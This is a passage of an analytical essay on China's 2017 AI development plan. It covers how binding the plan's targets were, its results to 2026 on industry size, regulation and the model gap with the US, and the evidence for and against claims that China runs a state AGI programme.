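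### The case for taking the plan seriously

Washington still had good reasons to pay attention. Creemers had warned against dismissing a document on which officials had used political capital. The provinces' policies proved him right about the response to the plan, even if nobody can add up the money. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy.

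Sheehan, who followed the plan closely in China, concluded in 2025 that it had "a real material impact". He remembered a surge of start-ups and a major expansion of research. He thought the plan had accelerated both by persuading private investors and students, as well as officials, that AI was the field to be in. He acknowledged that no one could fully separate the plan's effect from growth already under way.

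Research on the funds supports part of his account. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that private funds tended to follow government ones, and that government funds backed companies that had weaker records but later grew faster. According to SCCEI's summary of their work, 71% of the AI companies that received both kinds of money got the government's first. One would expect that order if investors treated official support as a signal, but it doesn't prove that government money attracted the rest, because government funds may invest at an earlier stage.

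Allen's evidence is about what China's leaders intended. He went to China four times in the second half of 2018 and spoke to diplomats, military researchers and executives. He became convinced that the leadership, including Xi, saw being at the forefront of AI as critical to military and economic power. Some of this rests on private conversations with people who knew they were talking to an American analyst, and Allen warned that any generalisation about China's leaders would oversimplify. His public evidence is stronger. In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, which the party reserves for high priorities, and called for China to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Earlier that year the armed forces had opened two research centres for AI and unmanned systems, each with more than 100 research staff.

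American readers could therefore have dismissed every inflated spending figure and still concluded that Chinese leaders were serious. They had less reason to conclude that the leaders could achieve the plan's goals. *AI Policy and China*, a later look at the plan by DigiChina, the project that had translated it, describes the effort since 2017 as "remarkable". It also suggests that the plan's drafters might admit that the dated targets were "educated guesses".

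The mechanism also depends on local wealth. Sheehan reports that Chinese fiscal revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and that income from land sales, which had paid for many local projects, has declined. He therefore doubts that the AI Plus programme will get the same response as the 2017 plan, though he also sees reasons for optimism, such as the richest cities' healthier finances. If the plans were fully binding, their success would depend less on how much money each city had.

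### A matter of degree

The three tests give different results for different parts of the plan, and for what people did in response, so the plan does not have to be classed as a whole as either an aspiration or a commitment.

| Item | Who was responsible | Money | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China becomes a main or major world centre by 2030 | Nobody in particular | None assigned | None |
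| AI megaproject | Science ministry, with other departments | State grants, total undisclosed | None in the plan |
| Nanjing's AI fund | The development zone | 8 billion yuan announced | Perhaps a missed promotion |
| Changping's tracking software | The district police | 2.75 million yuan | The police go without the software |
| Start-up with a buyback clause | The company, often its founder | Paid in by investors | Repayment with interest |

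The distinction is a matter of degree, and an item can be high on one test and low on another. The Nanjing fund was large, at least on paper, but carried little prospect of a penalty. The police order was tiny but quite firm. The degree can also change over time, as it did for the chip fund when its managers invested the money.

Smaller, more local obligations were generally firmer. The goal of world leadership, which Americans quoted most often, was the least binding part of the effort. The purchases and contracts that did bind people were too small and scattered to attract much notice in Washington. Sheehan expects American politicians to read the AI Plus programme in the same way, citing its dates and targets as proof that China has a plan to dominate. He argues that officials often write such targets too vaguely to measure, and that what matters is how people respond to the signal.

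## Results to 2026, and the claim that China had an AGI programme

Two of the plan's three deadlines, 2020 and 2025, have passed. The State Council's targets for those years covered the size of the AI industry, China's technical standing, and laws and ethical rules.

| Target in the plan | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: core industry over 150 billion yuan | Between about 150 billion and 340 billion | Met |
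| 2020: related industries over 1 trillion yuan | About 570 billion, on one estimate | Probably missed |
| 2020: technology in step with advanced countries | More research papers than America, but of lower quality | Partly met |
| 2020: first ethical norms and rules in some areas | Governance principles in 2019, few binding rules | Partly met |
| 2025: core industry over 400 billion yuan | 700 to 900 billion in 2024, with 1.2 trillion expected for 2025 | Met |
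| 2025: related industries over 5 trillion yuan | No comparable figure | Unknown |
| 2025: world-leading in some technologies and applications | Ahead in freely downloadable models, behind overall | Met |
| 2025: first set of laws and norms, and the ability to assess safety | Binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, but no general AI law | Mostly met |

### Counting the industry

The most quoted figures come from *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), the yearly industry report of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT estimated that the core AI industry passed 900 billion yuan in 2024, 24% more than the year before, and expected it to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. On these figures, the industry reached three times its 2025 target and passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early.

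CAICT has a stake in how the plan's results are judged. According to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025), it belongs to the industry ministry, which was one of the bodies carrying out the plan. CAICT also used the plan's term, "core" AI industry, without defining it alongside the figures.

The breakdown in TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) suggests that CAICT's definition is broad. Of the 2024 total, infrastructure accounted for 310 billion yuan, AI models and the frameworks for building them for only 32 billion, and applications for 567 billion. Smartphones, computers and connected cars with AI features drove the growth in applications. Much of this revenue wouldn't count if the core included only firms whose main product is AI. But the State Council never listed the firms it had in mind, and it named smart devices and vehicles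 among the new AI industries it wanted, so CAICT could defend its choice.

Even a much stricter count supports the claim that China met its 2025 target. Without any applications, the 2024 total is about 341 billion yuan, which would have had to grow by 17% to reach 400 billion in 2025. Infrastructure alone had grown by 54% the year before. But the claim that China has already met its 2030 target depends on including the phones and cars.

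Other official bodies give lower totals. The China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the country's domain names, put the industry at just over 700 billion yuan in 2024, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) claims that the capital's core industry was worth nearly 350 billion yuan, half the national total, which also implies about 700 billion. These totals fall short of CAICT's by about half of the 2025 target.

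The results for 2020 are even less certain. The consulting firm iResearch put the core industry at about 151 billion yuan that year, almost exactly on target. The internet centre reported growth of more than 20% a year for several years, and applying that rate backwards from its 2024 total gives about 340 billion for 2020. iResearch also put related industries at about 570 billion yuan, little more than half the target. For 2025, the category of related industries has become too vague to measure, because AI is now in most phones, many cars and a growing number of factories.

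### Rules

The target for regulation attracted little attention in Washington, but China has largely met it. The Japan Science and Technology Agency lists rules from March 2022 that make companies register their recommendation algorithms and disclose more about how they work, and a July 2024 guide to technical standards for the whole industry. Rules on generative AI came in August 2023, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 generative AI services with the internet regulator. Registration involves a safety assessment, which is roughly what the State Council had asked for. But by the end of 2025 China still had no general AI law, only separate rules for particular uses.

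### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months or as a percentage, and the results can seem to contradict each other.

One way to measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months is to find the earliest American model that was as good as a new Chinese one and compare their release dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In April, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and that the gap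 had stayed between four and 14 months.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between US and Chinese AI, measured by test scores, at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is state-run, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg found.

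Six months and 3% can both be right, because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of high-school mathematics competition problems, against 98.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Averaging over many easy tests makes the gap look tiny. The software test is more informative, partly because CAISI keeps it private, so developers can't train their models on it. CAISI is an American agency and may have some interest in finding an American lead, but it ran the Chinese model on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

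The best case for parity came in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the model significantly weaker than the latest frontier models on hacking tasks.

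The gap may since have stopped shrinking. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, and gave export controls as one cause. Most estimates of the gap in months are between four and nine, which puts China second but close enough to be a serious competitor.

China leads more clearly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both scored about 145 in 2025. OpenAI's main open-weight model scored 140, though Google's best closed model scored 154. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's models. China may also lead in putting driverless taxis on the road. In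 DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the law professor Angela Zhang counted more than 20 Chinese cities with them, against six American cities that allow a commercial service. The number of cities doesn't show how many people use the taxis, but the State Council's target for 2025 was a lead in only "some" technologies and applications, and these two examples are enough to meet it.

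### Grading Schmidt's three steps

Eric Schmidt's 2017 summary of the plan does worse on the same evidence.

| Schmidt's version | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| By 2020 "they will have caught up" | China published more AI papers than the United States but trailed in quality | Mostly wrong |
| By 2025 "they will be better than us" | Every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 was American | Wrong |
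| By 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI" | Chinese models were still some months behind in 2026 | Open, but doubtful |

The first grade is the least certain, because the tests that analysts now use for comparison hardly existed in 2020. The second is clear, because China met the plan's 2025 target for "some" technologies but not Schmidt's broader version of it.

Schmidt's milder prediction, that China might reach parity by late 2022, was more accurate. The date was too early, but he was right to expect both a continuing American lead and fast Chinese progress. In 2018 Ding's index put China's AI capability at half of America's. Anyone who took that as a reason to ignore China would have been more surprised by what followed than someone who had believed Schmidt.

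### Why success doesn't settle how to read the plan

Chinese AI has done well since 2017, but it is hard to establish how much the government contributed. People who were alarmed by the plan sometimes treat this success as proof that they read it correctly, but they had said that the plan would produce it.

In November 2017 the science ministry picked four companies to lead national AI projects. Baidu got driverless cars, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech. Only Alibaba later became a leading developer of open-weight models, which weren't part of its assignment. DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models caused most of the alarm in 2025 and 2026, were founded in 2023. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of it before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology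 shares in early 2025. Gul thinks China's advantage is that it has dozens of strong developers, none of them indispensable. Officials may have encouraged that variety, but they could hardly have chosen the winners in advance.

The plan's drafters couldn't have chosen the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because Google researchers published it in June 2017, a month before the State Council released the plan. The drafters gave more space to other ideas, such as the pooled intelligence of crowds.

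Z.ai fits the official story better. Researchers from Tsinghua, a leading state university, founded it in 2019, when money and students were flowing into AI partly because of the plan. Many engineers at the private companies probably chose their degrees around the same time. The plan could therefore have added a good deal to China's supply of talent without anyone in Beijing directing the results.

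Chinese leaders themselves seem dissatisfied with the state's role. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at Georgetown's CSET, noted in the DigiChina collection that too many Chinese discoveries stay in state universities and institutes. The five-year plan of March 2026 gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners in state-funded projects. Murphy took this as a tacit admission that the problem was getting worse.

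American export controls make the forecasts even harder to judge. The controls of October 2022 cut Chinese companies off from the best chips, and these companies now have far less computing power than their rivals. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Without the controls, Chinese models might have come closer to Schmidt's second step. Because a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts, the failure of his timetable is only weak evidence that it was unreasonable in 2017.

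The controls also had two effects that no one forecast in 2017. They pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently, and they made Chinese planning more concerned with security. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, credits efficiency with much of the companies' recent progress. Luong adds that publishing models openly lets Chinese developers build on one another's work and stay near the frontier with limited computing power. Paul Triolo found the 2026 five-year plan more concerned with security than the previous plan, which officials drafted before the controls.

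Some of the progress may have come from distilling American models, which means training a model on their answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, though analysts told Osmonbekov that it wasn't the only explanation for the narrowing gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work. If the accusations are true, Schmidt's later steps are less likely, because copying helps a follower keep up more than it helps one overtake.

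### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

A separate claim is that the plan was, or concealed, a drive for AGI. The earliest known version dates from 2017, when Sam Altman, seeking government funding, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to an April 2026 report in The New Yorker. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the agencies found no evidence of such a project. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch" (The New Yorker, quoted in Transformer).

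The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It was secret, had one product and one chain of command, and took whatever money it needed. The 2017 plan, by contrast, was a published document with a very long list of technologies and no budget. Altman made his claim the year the plan was released, but neither account records him citing it, so the plan may have had nothing to do with the claim.

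The evidence for the meeting is a magazine account published nine years later. The agencies' failure to find a Chinese project is better evidence, since they could use secret material as well as public documents. They could still have missed a project that was just starting, or one that didn't resemble what they were looking for.

### The case for a Chinese AGI programme

The plan gives this reading a little support. It lists the mathematics of AGI as a research topic under the heading of big data. It also calls for major breakthroughs in "brain-inspired intelligence" and "autonomous intelligence" by 2030. Brain-inspired research tries to copy how the brain encodes information, remembers and learns. A machine that could do all this as well as a brain, and act on its own, would be close to AGI even if the drafters didn't call it that.

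William Hannas, a linguist and former CIA officer at CSET, has made the most thorough case that China is pursuing AGI. He and his colleagues work mainly from Chinese scientific papers and institutes' descriptions of their research. In *China AI-Brain Research* (2020), they described a nationwide effort since 2016 to merge AI with neuroscience. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) identified 30 Chinese institutions working on at least one route to general AI, such as machine learning, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers. *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) concluded that the scientific literature bore out China's public claim to be working towards AGI.

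Some official statements support him. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policy body, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI, and a month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The capital also has the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by the scientist Zhu Songchun. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. CAICT's 2026 report describes the future of the field as a "road towards" AGI, though one with several uncertain turning points.

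People in China are working on AGI, some of them with state money. But scientists in many countries study these subjects, and 30 institutions with different methods could be a national programme or a large research system. Scientific papers rarely include the information needed to tell which: who set the institutions' goals, how much money they received specifically for AGI, and whether anyone could move that money between them.

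The Chinese term adds to the uncertainty. *通用人工智能* is used for AGI, but it translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe any system with many uses. An official who promotes it may mean a versatile chatbot rather than a machine that can replace human thought.

### The case against

If AGI were a national priority, one would expect it to be prominent in the documents that tell officials what to do.

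| Document | Treatment of AGI | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI plan, July 2017 | One research topic in a list | Aspiration at most |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Officials should attach importance to it | Aspiration |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Not mentioned | None |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | China will "explore" paths to it | Aspiration |

AI Plus is the fullest statement of current policy, and its main targets are adoption rates. The planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the economy by spreading through it. In Transformer, Yi-Ling Liu contrasts this view with the American idea of AI as a decisive weapon.

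The five-year plan is a better test of how much AI in general matters to Beijing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also found much competitive language, including a call to win "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition", and thought it strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI plan. An American reader could reasonably conclude that China sees AI as a contest. But the plan mentions only that China will "explore" AGI, with no date, sum or responsible body. The writer Johanna Costigan called the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", but noted that they do exist.

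Funding and computing power also suggest that China had no state AGI programme. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Liu argues that a serious state drive for AGI would require the government to pool computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. That claim is slightly too strong if applied to the future, because the five-year plan includes national computing hubs and possibly the construction of very large clusters. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the national computing network as a way to send work to underused data centres, which is quite different from giving one laboratory the machines to train a giant model.

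Hannas has a serious reply to the argument from computing power. He thinks Chinese scientists are following several routes to AGI, some of which may not need enormous clusters. Liu's own reporting supports him. She writes that Zhu doubts larger language models will lead to AGI, and that he and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computing, believe AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. American analysts who look only for data centres could miss such work.

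But the reply also makes the claim harder to test. If a programme needs no unusual amount of computing power, money or central control, almost any Chinese research on brains or robots could count as part of it. Hannas has good evidence that China wants AGI and is studying several ways to reach it, but the public evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Beijing has organised a race to get there first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had already disputed that stronger claim in The Wire China.

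### An American project in reply

In the first recommendation of its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work or fail, cites the recommendation as a sign of growing calls for the government to help secure frontier research.

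The commission's recommendation defined AGI but gave no evidence that China was trying to build it. A chapter of the report on emerging technologies compared the two countries in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. That same week, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report didn't substantiate this claim.

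The same commission had pressed Kania at its 2019 hearing for proof of the Chinese military's aims. In 2024 it recommended a much larger response, based on less specific evidence than she had given. Chinese progress in AI was a reason to invest in American research, but justifying a crash programme for AGI required evidence that Beijing had one too, or an argument that the United States should build AGI whatever China was doing.
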